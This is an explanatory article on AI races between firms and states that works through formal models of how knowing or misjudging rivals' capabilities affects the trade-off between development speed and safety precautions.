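# Misjudged rivals and the danger of knowing their capabilities in AI races

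## What do rivals in an AI race know about each other?

In an AI race, companies or states try to build more powerful artificial intelligence before their rivals do. They expect to gain far more by finishing first than second. Companies want customers and revenue, and states want economic and military power. Some writers think the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could dominate all the others.

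Competitors in an AI race act on what they believe about each other, and those beliefs may be wrong. A laboratory that thinks its nearest rival is a month behind will plan its next year differently from one that thinks its nearest rival is two years behind. So it matters what rivals can find out about each other, how accurate that information is, and whether having it makes them more or less careful.

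### Who is racing

The best-known companies in the AI race are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all American. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon backed the idea. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from that episode. The obstacle it describes is that each firm may think that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead. Fudenberg and Koh model profit-maximising firms, but they think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

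Talk of an AI race between the United States and China is common in Washington. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) see no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they note that much of the lobbying for the idea of a race comes from a technology industry with an interest in it. In their view, Washington has not consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip sales to China. But they warn that China may feel compelled to race if the idea becomes widely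 accepted. A rival can therefore be wrong about whether the other side is racing at all.

### Why speed competes with safety

Precautions take time and computing power. A careful developer tests a model before releasing it, assigns staff and chips to safety research, and sometimes holds a model back. A competitor that skips these steps develops its system sooner. If it then loses control of that system, much of the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision, so its own losses give it too little reason to take precautions.

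Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the first formal model of this safety-speed trade-off. In their model, "capability" means only how well placed a racer is to build the technology if it trades no safety for speed. Suppose laboratory A would need ten months to build and fully test a system, and laboratory B would need eleven. A has the higher capability, so it is the leader, the racer that is ahead at the time, and B is the laggard. If B now drops two months of tests, it will finish in nine months and win with the same capability as before but a more dangerous system.

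In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 participants and had them choose each round between Safe development, which moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved a player one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice raised the chance that the player would suffer a setback after winning or tying. The researchers expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk rose from 60% to 90%, but found no significant difference. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was an Unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round. Players who had fallen behind also chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, but the evidence for this is weaker. The effect of being ahead after both players had chosen Safe was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest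 versions of the analysis, and only narrowly. The researchers also looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had found no significant effects.

Still, the players were reacting to a rival whose last move they could see. Developers of AI seldom have that.

### What one racer can find out about another

Much of what outsiders try to learn concerns compute, the computing power available to train and run AI models. Most compute comes from specialised chips, which differ widely in performance, so analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, a unit based on the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth, publishes a database called *AI Chip Sales*. It divides the number of operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform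 about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calls the unit an imperfect proxy because it is based on chips' specifications, and real performance can differ.

Export controls and remote access make compute hard to track across borders. Export controls are the US rules that restrict sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Remote access means renting chips in another country over the internet. A company in Shanghai could train a model on chips in Malaysia without importing any, and a count of China's data centres would miss that compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (2026) therefore includes estimated use of Western cloud services in its count, along with chip shipments, smuggling reports and China's own production.

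A racer may want to know at least five things about a rival, and each comes to light in its own way:

- Analysts estimate a rival's compute from chipmakers' earnings, customs records and satellite photographs. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, sized a site in Inner Mongolia largely from the cooling equipment visible on its roofs.
- Its released models are open to testing by anyone who can use them, so a competitor can run the same tests on its own models and compare the scores.
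- Its unreleased models become known through announcements, leaks, spying and staff who change employers. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, lists hiring a rival's employees among the ordinary ways in which firms learn each other's secrets.
- Its precautions are visible mainly in what it chooses to publish, such as safety policies and test results, and in incidents that show where the precautions failed.
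- Whether it is speeding up or slowing down shows, roughly, in its release dates, chip purchases and spending plans. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026) sets the $53 billion that the Chinese company Alibaba plans to invest in AI over three years against about $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone.

Most of these signs give only partial information, and several arrive late. A released model shows what its developer could do some months ago, and the developer may have something much better by now. In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, which includes this delay, the longer a firm can hide its progress, the larger the lead it can build before its rival can respond. Spending plans can change. A published safety policy is evidence of a company's intentions, but outsiders usually cannot check how closely the company followed it under pressure.

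Even where rivals can count each other's resources, the count does not show who is ahead. Rendall and colleagues contrast AI with planes and missiles, which an adversary could at least count, and they describe existing assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could look at the same evidence and reach different conclusions about who is ahead. A racer may not know its own position well either. Armstrong and colleagues observed in 2013 that research groups knew what people and resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build, or by which route, and so in effect did not know their own capability. Laboratories have learned a great deal since then, but they still cannot work out how far off the goal is just by counting their chips.

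Bostrom points out that secrecy can backfire, because a rival who notices that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that it is worth pursuing and work harder on it. Openness can also help rivals, because demonstrating that something is possible, even without giving any details, can make others more likely to succeed in copying it. A new model therefore gives competitors information about the state of the race and sometimes helps them advance.

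### Two different dangers

Writers on AI races often conflate two worries that need different remedies. The first is that racers will know the race is close, and the second is that they will misjudge the gap between them.

A leader that knows it is two months ahead has a strong reason to skip two months of extra safety tests, because they would use up its whole lead. Its recklessness comes from a true belief, so this is a case of what Bostrom calls an information hazard, a risk that arises when true information spreads and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon is an obvious example. A milder one is a job applicant who loses out because a rival knew more, though nobody meant any harm. Bostrom's definition leaves out harm from false information, so it doesn't cover a leader that skips tests because it has misjudged its rivals.

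Now suppose that an alarmed leader believes its lead is two months when it is really a year. It has the same reason to skip the tests, but the risk is needless, since it could have taken the two months to test and still been ten months ahead. A complacent leader that is two months ahead but thinks it has a year may run every test, which is good for safety at first, and then lose to a competitor that ran none. A laggard that underestimates the gap may stay in a race it would otherwise have abandoned, while one that overestimates it may give up or decide that only a gamble can save it. Rendall and colleagues raise a graver possibility, that two states might go to war because each believes it has a good chance of winning.

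The danger of knowing rivals' capabilities and the danger of misjudging them both have serious support. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, disaster is least likely when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But in the late 1950s, many Americans wrongly believed in a "missile gap", with the Soviet Union pulling ahead in long-range missiles, and that belief fed an American buildup.

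If the danger comes from accurate knowledge of a close race, secrecy helps and disclosure hurts. If it comes from a false belief, disclosure is the natural remedy, but how much it helps depends on the direction of the error. Telling an alarmed leader that it is a year ahead should calm it. Telling a complacent leader that it is only two months ahead corrects its mistake but recreates the first danger, because it now knows the race is close. Secrecy can also get in the way of the trust that rivals would need to reach any agreement, as Armstrong and colleagues concede in a footnote.

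### Why the United States and China are the hard case

Published estimates agree that the United States has more AI compute than China, but differ on how much more. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (2026) estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at nine to one. Two weeks later, Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), put it at roughly seven to one and estimated that the leading American laboratories were six to nine months ahead of their Chinese counterparts. Brookings puts the lag in models at several months or more.

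These differences matter for policy because the larger the lead, the more cautious the leader can be without being overtaken. Parrack argues that America's advantage comes more from its compute than from being a few months ahead in research, and that it therefore seems able to slow down without losing its lead. Someone who thinks the advantage is smaller, or that China has found a way around the export controls, will be less willing to risk slowing down.

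Each side also keeps secrets. When the Federal Reserve (2026) charted US and Chinese AI computing clusters, it treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds, citing limited coverage and the general opacity of China's computing infrastructure. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Even an accurate count of the chips would not show how they are used, and ChinaTalk argues that Washington cannot know this without better information about who the customers are.

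America's chips are easier to count than China's, but its best models are harder to observe. Fudenberg and Koh point to the gap between the capabilities AI firms have deployed and those they keep in-house, often without disclosing them. A Chinese laboratory can test an American model the day it is released, but it learns little from this about what the developer is already using internally. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to promote secrecy, so the harder the two countries compete, the less each may be able to learn about how far ahead or behind it is.

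## Why could knowing rivals' capabilities make a race more dangerous?

The claim that rivals may be safer knowing less about each other comes from a race model that Armstrong and colleagues released in 2013 as a technical report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and published in the journal *AI and Society* in 2016. They called the finding surprising. The algebra behind it is short enough to follow in full, and it shows that the danger of public knowledge depends on how hostile the teams are and how much skill matters.

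### The set-up

A number of teams, n, compete to build the first AI. Each team's capability is a number drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ (mu), with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins and switches on its AI. The AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's s. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is equally bad for every team.

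Because capability and safety share one scale, µ measures how much capability matters relative to risk-taking. Suppose taking every precaution delays a team by one year. If µ is 4, the strongest possible team is four years ahead of the weakest, and a team that drops all its precautions makes up only one of those years. If µ is 1, the weakest possible team can catch up with the strongest by taking no precautions while the strongest takes them all. When µ is close to zero, capability hardly matters, and the only stable outcome is that no team takes any precautions.

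A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of an enmity of 0.4, meaning that a team regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, which would describe teams that prefer disaster to a rival's victory.

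Enmity (e) depends on how bad a disaster would be as well as on how much the teams dislike each other. If two hostile governments come to believe a disaster would kill everyone, e falls even if they are as hostile as ever, because losing the race seems less bad relative to a disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats the harm from a disaster as a separate quantity that can exceed the value of winning. It concludes that if states think this harm is great enough, each does best to pause.

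The teams choose their safety levels at the same time. Armstrong and colleagues find a Nash equilibrium for each of three cases, which differ only in what the teams know about capabilities. In a Nash equilibrium, no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

### When nobody knows any capability

With no information, a team does not even know its own capability. Every team is in the same position, so all choose the same s and each has a 1/n chance of winning.

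Suppose one team considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, ε. The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's victory is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se, and the expected gain from the cut is ε × se/µ. The cost arises when the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n, and now wins with a slightly more dangerous AI. That cost is ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

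s = µ/(en)

or at s = 1, if the formula gives a higher number than that. For two teams with the maximum enmity of 1, a µ of 1 gives a safety level of one half, so a disaster is as likely as not. A µ of 2 already gives full safety.

### When each team knows only its own

With private information, a team can fit its precautions to its own capability, x. It wins if every other team has a lower capability, which happens with probability (x/µ) raised to the power n − 1. The same comparison of gain and cost now gives

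s(x) = x/(en − e + 1)

again with a ceiling of 1. For two teams with an enmity of 1, that is x/2. Weak teams cut the most. They seldom win, so making a victory more dangerous costs them little, while a strong team expects to win and wants the prize to be worth having.

Weak teams usually lose, but their cuts in safety still put pressure on the teams above them. In a race between two teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, capabilities run from 0 to 2. A team that knows its capability is 1 has the same even chance of winning as a team that knows nothing about capabilities, yet it takes only half the possible precautions, while the ignorant team takes all of them. This happens because weaker teams cut more than stronger ones, which squeezes scores into a range from 0 to 1. A small cut in safety therefore moves a team past twice as many possible rivals as it would if everyone took the same precautions.

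### When everyone knows everyone's

With public information, what matters is the leader's lead over the team in second place. Call the lead Δ (delta) and the leader's safety level s. To match the leader's score, the runner-up has to make up for its lower capability by setting its own safety at s − Δ. If it wins that way, its payoff is s − Δ. If it holds back and lets the leader win, its payoff is s(1 − e). It has no reason to overtake as long as

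s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which is the same as s ≤ Δ/e.

So the leader sets its safety at Δ/e, or at 1 if its lead, Δ, is at least e. At Δ/e, the runner-up is indifferent between matching the leader and letting it win. The leader would gain nothing by taking fewer precautions, because it is already winning. If it took more, the runner-up would overtake it.

Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The runner-up could match the leader's score with a safety level of 0.2, for a payoff of 0.2, or hold back and receive half of 0.4, also 0.2. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the runner-up would overtake, because it could win with a safety level just under 0.3, which is better than the 0.25 it would get from losing.

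A leader with an enmity of 1 spends exactly its lead on precautions, so if it is two months ahead, it runs two months of tests. With an enmity of 0.5, it can spend twice its lead, because the runner-up would have to take so much risk to overtake it that winning would not be worthwhile.

The runner-up also reduces its safety precautions. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) extend the model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In the special case that matches the original model, they find that the runner-up sets its safety at (1 − e) times the leader's, where e is the level of enmity. When the lead is smaller than e, this makes the runner-up's score equal to the leader's, and the leader wins the tie. With an enmity of 1, the runner-up takes no precautions at all. The runner-up does no harm in this model because it never gets to switch on its AI.

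Public knowledge of capabilities therefore makes a race safer when the gap is wide, because the leader then takes every precaution, and more dangerous when the gap is narrow. Whether it makes races more dangerous on average depends on how often each case occurs.

### How the risks compare

The chance of disaster follows from averaging the winner's risk over all the capabilities the teams might have drawn. For two teams, the formulas give these figures:

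| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The top row is easy to check by hand. When two numbers are drawn at random between 0 and 1, the larger averages two thirds and the gap between them averages one third. With private information, the winner's safety is half its capability, so it averages one third. With public information, the winner's safety equals the gap, which also averages one third. The chance of disaster is therefore two thirds in both cases. With an enmity of 1, private and public information are equally dangerous for any µ up to 1, and public information is more dangerous above that.

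Ignorance is the safest condition in every row. The relative gap between private and public information widens as skill becomes more important. When µ doubles from 4 to 8 with an enmity of 1, the risk falls by three quarters with private information, from 8% to 2%, but only by about half with public information, from 23% to 12%.

With private information, only teams with low capability take risks, and one of them can win only if all the others are weak too. With two teams and µ = 4, a team takes risks if its capability is below 2. The chance that both are below 2 is one in four, and the winner's average risk is then one third, which gives the 8% risk. The chance that any one team is weak is proportional to 1/µ, so the chance that all n teams are weak is proportional to 1/µⁿ.

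With public information, a close runner-up is enough to make the leader cut corners, however capable the two teams are. For µ = 4 and an enmity of 1, the gap is small enough for this about 44% of the time, and the leader's average risk in those cases is a little over one half. As µ grows, the chance of such a close finish falls only as 1/µ.

The order reverses in the bottom row of the table, where enmity is 0.5 and µ is 1. Public information is safer there, with a 42% chance of disaster against 56% for private information. For two teams with that enmity, public information stays safer until µ reaches about 1.7. Lowering enmity reduces the risk more when teams can see each other's capabilities. With public information, the risk depends only on the ratio of µ to enmity, so halving enmity helps as much as doubling µ. Halving enmity helps less with private information, where two teams at µ =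 1 still face a one-in-three chance of disaster even as enmity approaches zero. A team of middling capability might want to take more precautions, but it cannot see whether its rival is weaker, and it fears losing to a weaker team that takes fewer.

Adding teams always increases the danger with no information or public information. With private information, it can reduce the danger when µ is high, because a crowded field is less likely to have a weak winner. At an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly with private information, from 4.7% to 4.0%, but raises it from 12% to 27% with public information. A crowded field usually has a team close behind the leader, and the leader knows this when capabilities are public.

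### What follows for secrecy

Armstrong and colleagues think outsiders have little power over what teams know. They recommend that outsiders use what power they have to encourage teams to share more when µ and enmity are both low, and to keep their knowledge secret when either is higher. The abstract of the 2016 version adds that any lessons for safety depend on the results holding up in more realistic models.

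The model's safest case, in which teams don't know even their own capabilities, is also the hardest to bring about, because a team that has measured its capability cannot forget it. Most real competitors can only choose between private and public information, and which is safer depends on how much skill matters (µ) and how hostile the rivals are (e). Nobody has measured either for AI. Advice to keep capabilities secret therefore rests on a guess that rivals are hostile enough, or that skill matters enough, to make public knowledge more dangerous.

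Secrecy can also damage trust, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, and by their own formulas this could outweigh its benefit. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 2, the risk of disaster is 23% if their capabilities are public. Secrecy lowers it to 19%, provided that the teams feel the same about each other as before. If secrecy creates enough suspicion to raise enmity to about 0.66, the risk returns to 23%. If it raises enmity to 1, the risk is 33%.

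Reducing enmity, by contrast, lowers the risk in all three cases. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between nations and groups, sharing technology, merging into joint projects and agreeing on common aims. Bova and colleagues use the model to examine a "windfall clause", under which companies pledge to give a share of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. Losing then matters less to a company, because part of the winner's profit goes to something it values. In the earlier example, the leader had a lead of 0.2, an enmity of 0.5 and a safety level of 0.4. Suppose all the companies pledge half their profits, and each regards the money going to these causes as only 20% as bad as a disaster. By their formula, the leader's safety level rises to 0.72, even though everyone knows how close the race is. They also find that companies that signed up early would rarely want to withdraw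 after learning each other's capabilities.

The case for secrecy also applies only to knowledge of capabilities. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* separates openness about capabilities from openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques and goals. In the model, sharing safety techniques would lower the risk regardless of what the teams know about each other. If better techniques halve how much full precautions slow a team down, that is equivalent to doubling µ. For two teams with an enmity of 1, raising µ from 2 to 4 lowers the risk from 33% to 8% with private information and from 42% to 23% with public information.

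### What the model assumes

The percentages are useful for comparing the cases, but they are not predictions about real AI. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team with no precautions will certainly cause a disaster, and that each extra unit of safety removes the same amount of risk. Few people who worry about AI think even a reckless race would certainly end in catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues, drawing on surveys of researchers, put the risk from racing at 15%. If dropping every precaution raised the risk only to 15%, a team would have less reason to keep its precautions, although the total risk could never exceed 15%.

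A laboratory that knows its own strength and keeps it secret has private information. The "no information" condition is more extreme, because in it a laboratory does not know even its own strength. Emery-Xu and colleagues regard it as a lower bound on what states know, since real states usually have at least some idea of how to build a new technology. An argument for secrecy that relies on the zeros in the table therefore assumes a condition that secrecy cannot create.

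No team holds a false belief in any of the three cases, so the extra danger from public information comes entirely from teams learning something true. Teams may not know a rival's capability, but they know the range it was drawn from and how likely each value is, and they know n, µ and e exactly. If a team with private information thinks it has a 30% chance of winning, its actual chance is 30%.

The missile gap was a false belief, so it is not an example of this result. Emery-Xu and colleagues classify the episode as a case of private information because the United States could not see Soviet capabilities and thought its own were comparatively low. That fairly describes what Washington could see, but it leaves out Washington's mistake. In the model, a state with private information is uncertain about its rival's capabilities but estimates the odds correctly. The United States had the odds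 badly wrong, so the model cannot show how such a mistake affects a race.

Each team also chooses its safety level only once, so it can't slow down, wait to see whether its rivals do the same, and speed up again if they don't. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that in practice teams might reach the equilibrium gradually, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the others' cuts, but the model doesn't include those steps. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin* that because the game is static, it leaves out questions about observing rivals and coordinating with them over time. So public information in this model can reveal that the race is close, but it can't help the teams keep a promise to slow down.

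In the model, it is also only the winner's safety that affects the outcome. A runner-up that takes no precautions does no damage, because its AI never runs. Real competitors test dangerous systems during the race, so a laboratory that ends up second could have an accident before anyone wins. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the outcome as well, the risk goes up in all three cases. Each racer bears the full loss of speed from its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit, so it takes fewer of them.

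Finally, the model assumes that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its margin. A runner-up that edges ahead goes from certain defeat to certain victory, which is why a close race puts so much pressure on the leader. Research is seldom so predictable, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when luck plays a large enough part, public information can become safer than private information, even between bitter enemies.

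## Does the result survive when luck helps decide the winner?

Emery-Xu and colleagues (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, online 2023, print 2024) change the original model so that the leader is no longer certain to win, and its chance of winning depends on the size of its lead. They show how much luck is needed to make public information about capabilities safer than private information.

### How luck enters the model

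Two racers choose their safety levels as before, and a racer's score is still its capability minus its safety level. If one racer's score is higher by d, its chance of winning is

1/(1 + exp(−m × d))

where exp is the exponential function and m is the decisiveness of the race. When m is zero, the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 wins about 62% of the time when m is 5 and about 99% of the time when m is 50. As m grows without bound, the higher score always wins, and the equations turn into those of Armstrong and colleagues. The 2013 result is therefore the extreme case of a race without luck.

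If full precautions would delay a racer by a year, a lead of 0.1 is worth about five weeks.

Luck makes cutting corners less rewarding. Suppose two racers know that they are equally capable, and both have a safety level of s. If one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. Winning is worth se more to it than losing, where e is enmity, so the expected gain is mε × se/4. The cost is ε/2, because half the time it would have won anyway and now wins with a slightly more dangerous technology. The gain and the cost balance when

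s = 2/(me)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives a higher number. With an enmity of 1, tied racers choose a safety level of 0.04 when m is 50, 0.4 when m is 5, and full safety when m is 2. In the original model they take no precautions at all.

Luck also adds a danger, because the laggard, who is usually less careful, sometimes wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the extra caution outweighs this danger when racers have no information or private information. In both cases, risk always rises with decisiveness unless the risk is zero. For public information, they prove only that risk is higher in a race without luck than in one decided almost entirely by luck.

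### The two effects of revealing capabilities

As in the original model, racers who learn each other's capabilities compete less if they are far apart and cut safety sharply if they are close. With an enmity of 0.9 and an m of 6, tied racers each choose a safety level of 0.37. If one racer leads by 0.96 in capability, the leader takes every precaution. The laggard still chooses a safety level of only about 0.30, but it wins just one race in six. At such high enmity, a wide gap improves safety almost entirely because the leader is cautious.

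Which effect is stronger depends on m. The main example in the article has an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability, µ, of 1.44. Its equations give roughly these chances of disaster:

| Decisiveness (m) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 28% | 18% |
| 6 | 5% | 43% | 44% |
| 10 | 11% | 47% | 52% |
| 20 | 16% | 49% | 55% |
| No luck | 20% | 49% | 49% |

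Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the most dangerous condition changes at m = 6. Private information is the most dangerous below that value, and public information is the most dangerous above it. Having no information is never more dangerous than having private information.

Adding a little luck to the race reduces the risk faster when information is public. Racers who know they are tied become much more careful, because a slight lead no longer guarantees victory. A racer with private information never had that guarantee, since its rival's capability could be anywhere between 0 and 1.44. A little extra randomness therefore hardly changes its odds, and it takes nearly the same risks as before.

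When m is 6, a lead is already fairly decisive. If full precautions delay a racer by a year, a racer with a six-month lead in score wins 95% of the time, and one with a five-week lead wins about 65% of the time. Public information is the more dangerous condition only if leads count for more than that. The threshold of 6 is specific to this example and would change with other values of enmity and µ.

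In the bottom row of the table, the original model surprisingly gives the same risk for these values, about 49%, with private and public information. Public information is more dangerous here only when luck plays a small part. With a higher µ, the two risks would differ even without luck, as in the earlier examples where skill mattered more.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which models two states that either race or pause, reaches a similar conclusion about luck. When Roussel and colleagues double the uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built and who would win, a pause is rational under a wider range of conditions, because certainty makes the leader confident and the laggard desperate. But they do not compare states that know each other's capabilities with states that don't, so their result supports the claim about luck and does not test the one about information.

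### The historical cases

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four Cold War cases, one for each combination of public or private capabilities and a small or large gap:

- The space race stands for public capabilities and a small gap. The United States had underestimated Soviet progress and had not hurried its own satellite. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower gave the American programme a higher priority, and the first American satellite went up less than four months later.
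- The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty stands for public capabilities and a large gap. Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons, but everyone could see how far behind they were, so racing would have been futile.
- South Africa's nuclear programme stands for private capabilities and a small gap. The country assembled its first weapon in secret in 1979 and had five more by 1990, without prompting its rivals to race.
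- The American missile buildup of the late 1950s stands for private capabilities and a large gap.

The cases show what the model's mechanisms might look like, but they are weak evidence that the model is right. The researchers picked one case for each combination, and most of the cases have other explanations. The treaty offered access to peaceful nuclear technology, and a country that raced would have risked international retaliation. South Africa is a poor example of a small gap, since it was far behind both superpowers. Sputnik revealed a close race, but it also corrected an American mistake. The researchers acknowledge that the space race also carried less risk of disaster than the others.

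They use the atomic bomb as an example of decisiveness changing during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody knew how far extra effort would advance a programme, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast accurately when it would have a bomb. Spending on the Manhattan Project reached 0.4% of American GDP by 1944. The project went ahead with its first test even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere.

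That sequence fits the claim that people take more risks as a race becomes more decisive. But the United States had also entered the war by 1942 and feared a German bomb, so we can't separate the effects of greater certainty and greater enmity in this case.

### When the loser can cause a disaster too

To let the loser's precautions affect the risk as well, Emery-Xu and colleagues use a weighted average of both racers' safety levels:

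overall safety = γ × winner's safety + (1 − γ) × loser's safety

The weight γ (gamma) ranges from 1, where only the winner matters, to 0.5, where the winner and loser matter equally. Risk rises as γ falls.

With no information, a winning racer now loses γ for each unit of safety it cut. If the rival wins, each unit cut makes that victory more dangerous by 1 − γ, but the racer values the victory at only 1 − e. Its equilibrium safety level is therefore the old one multiplied by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e). With an enmity of 0.9 and equal weights, the multiplier is 0.55. In the table's example with an m of 6, safety drops from 0.95 to 0.52, and the chance of disaster rises from 5% to 48%.

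When racers know their own capabilities, a lower γ adds a further danger by giving more weight to the loser's choices. The loser is more often the weaker racer, and weak racers take fewer precautions. But with private information and an enmity below 1, the weakest racers become more careful, since their precautions now matter even if they lose. The riskiest racers are then the moderately capable ones, who win more often than the weakest.

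How much weight the loser's precautions deserve depends on how AI develops. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an early draft of the same study, suggests a γ near 1 if one racer suddenly discovers the decisive algorithm while the others have only fairly safe systems. If progress is gradual, the weights should be nearly equal, because the laggards will also have powerful systems by the end. AI today looks closer to the gradual case, since several companies train and run powerful models at the same time. The low risks in the table are therefore probably underestimates for AI, because they count only the winner's precautions.

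### Are AI races decisive?

Predictable returns to computing power are a good reason to think that capability will matter more than luck. Emery and colleagues argue that if developers can reach transformative AI by running known algorithms on more chips, the racer with the most chips can be fairly sure of getting there first. If nobody knows which algorithm will work, developers have to search widely, and a weaker team may get lucky. They advise racers to conceal their performance in the first case and see benefits from sharing information about it in the second.

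AI that does AI research could make small leads matter even more. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) sets out the argument that once AI systems automate research, the pace of progress depends only on how good the best available systems are at it. The racer that reaches this point first, even by a small margin, would then improve faster than everyone else, and its lead would become insurmountable. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that being months behind "could mean being permanently left behind".

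Imitation, by contrast, can narrow the leader's advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that diminishing returns from more computing power and data make it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it. A laggard can also learn from the leader's models or steal them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) adds that rapid gains in computational efficiency help AI spread, and criticises American policy for assuming that a temporary advantage in speed will become permanent.

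Imitation can lower two quantities in the model. If a laggard can copy the leader during the race, today's lead is a weaker predictor of who will finish first, so m is lower. If it can copy the winner afterwards, losing is less bad for it, so enmity is lower. Self-accelerating research could raise both, by making a small lead harder to reverse and the prize larger.

OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) finds that models stay at the frontier of quality and price for only a few months, so leads in the market look short so far. Such frequent changes of leader show that the competitors are close together, which makes them weaker evidence of luck than they seem. In the model, close competition is the most dangerous situation if the final stage turns out to be decisive. The OECD also warns that the supply of compute, data and skills is highly concentrated and that first movers have advantages,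 both of which could make leads last longer.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses the same kind of formula for AI laboratories competing for commercial leadership, but measures leads in months. In the baseline, a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 2.5. A laboratory a year ahead of two equal rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with one third if all three are level.

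If full precautions delay a laboratory by a year, m is about 0.9. The delay would have to be more than six years for m to reach 6. On this estimate, AI races are well inside the range where public information is safer. But Gan derived the estimate by assuming a prize and finding the value at which the model's three laboratories would choose to spend half their compute on capability research, rather than measuring it from the record of past leaders. The estimate also describes a commercial contest, where customers can switch to a later model, and is little evidence of whether one state could use a short lead to dominate another.

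Decisiveness has a large effect on risk in Gan's model too. The baseline chance of catastrophe is 75%, a figure taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Halving the decisiveness of the contest lowers the chance to 49%, and doubling it raises the chance to 81%.

Decisiveness may rise as AI research matures, as it did with the atomic bomb. Disclosure could then help early in the race but do harm near the end. Racers can also misjudge decisiveness. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that both racers know it, but suggest that a state might cut corners just because it believes its rival sees the race as decisive. They also warn that unfounded hype about fast, certain progress could raise the risk.

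### More than two competitors

More competitors usually increase the pressure to move fast. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model firms that each get a share of a fixed pool of resources and divide it between speed and safety. When more firms share the pool, they shift resources from safety to speed. If the number of firms exceeds a critical level, the firms keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

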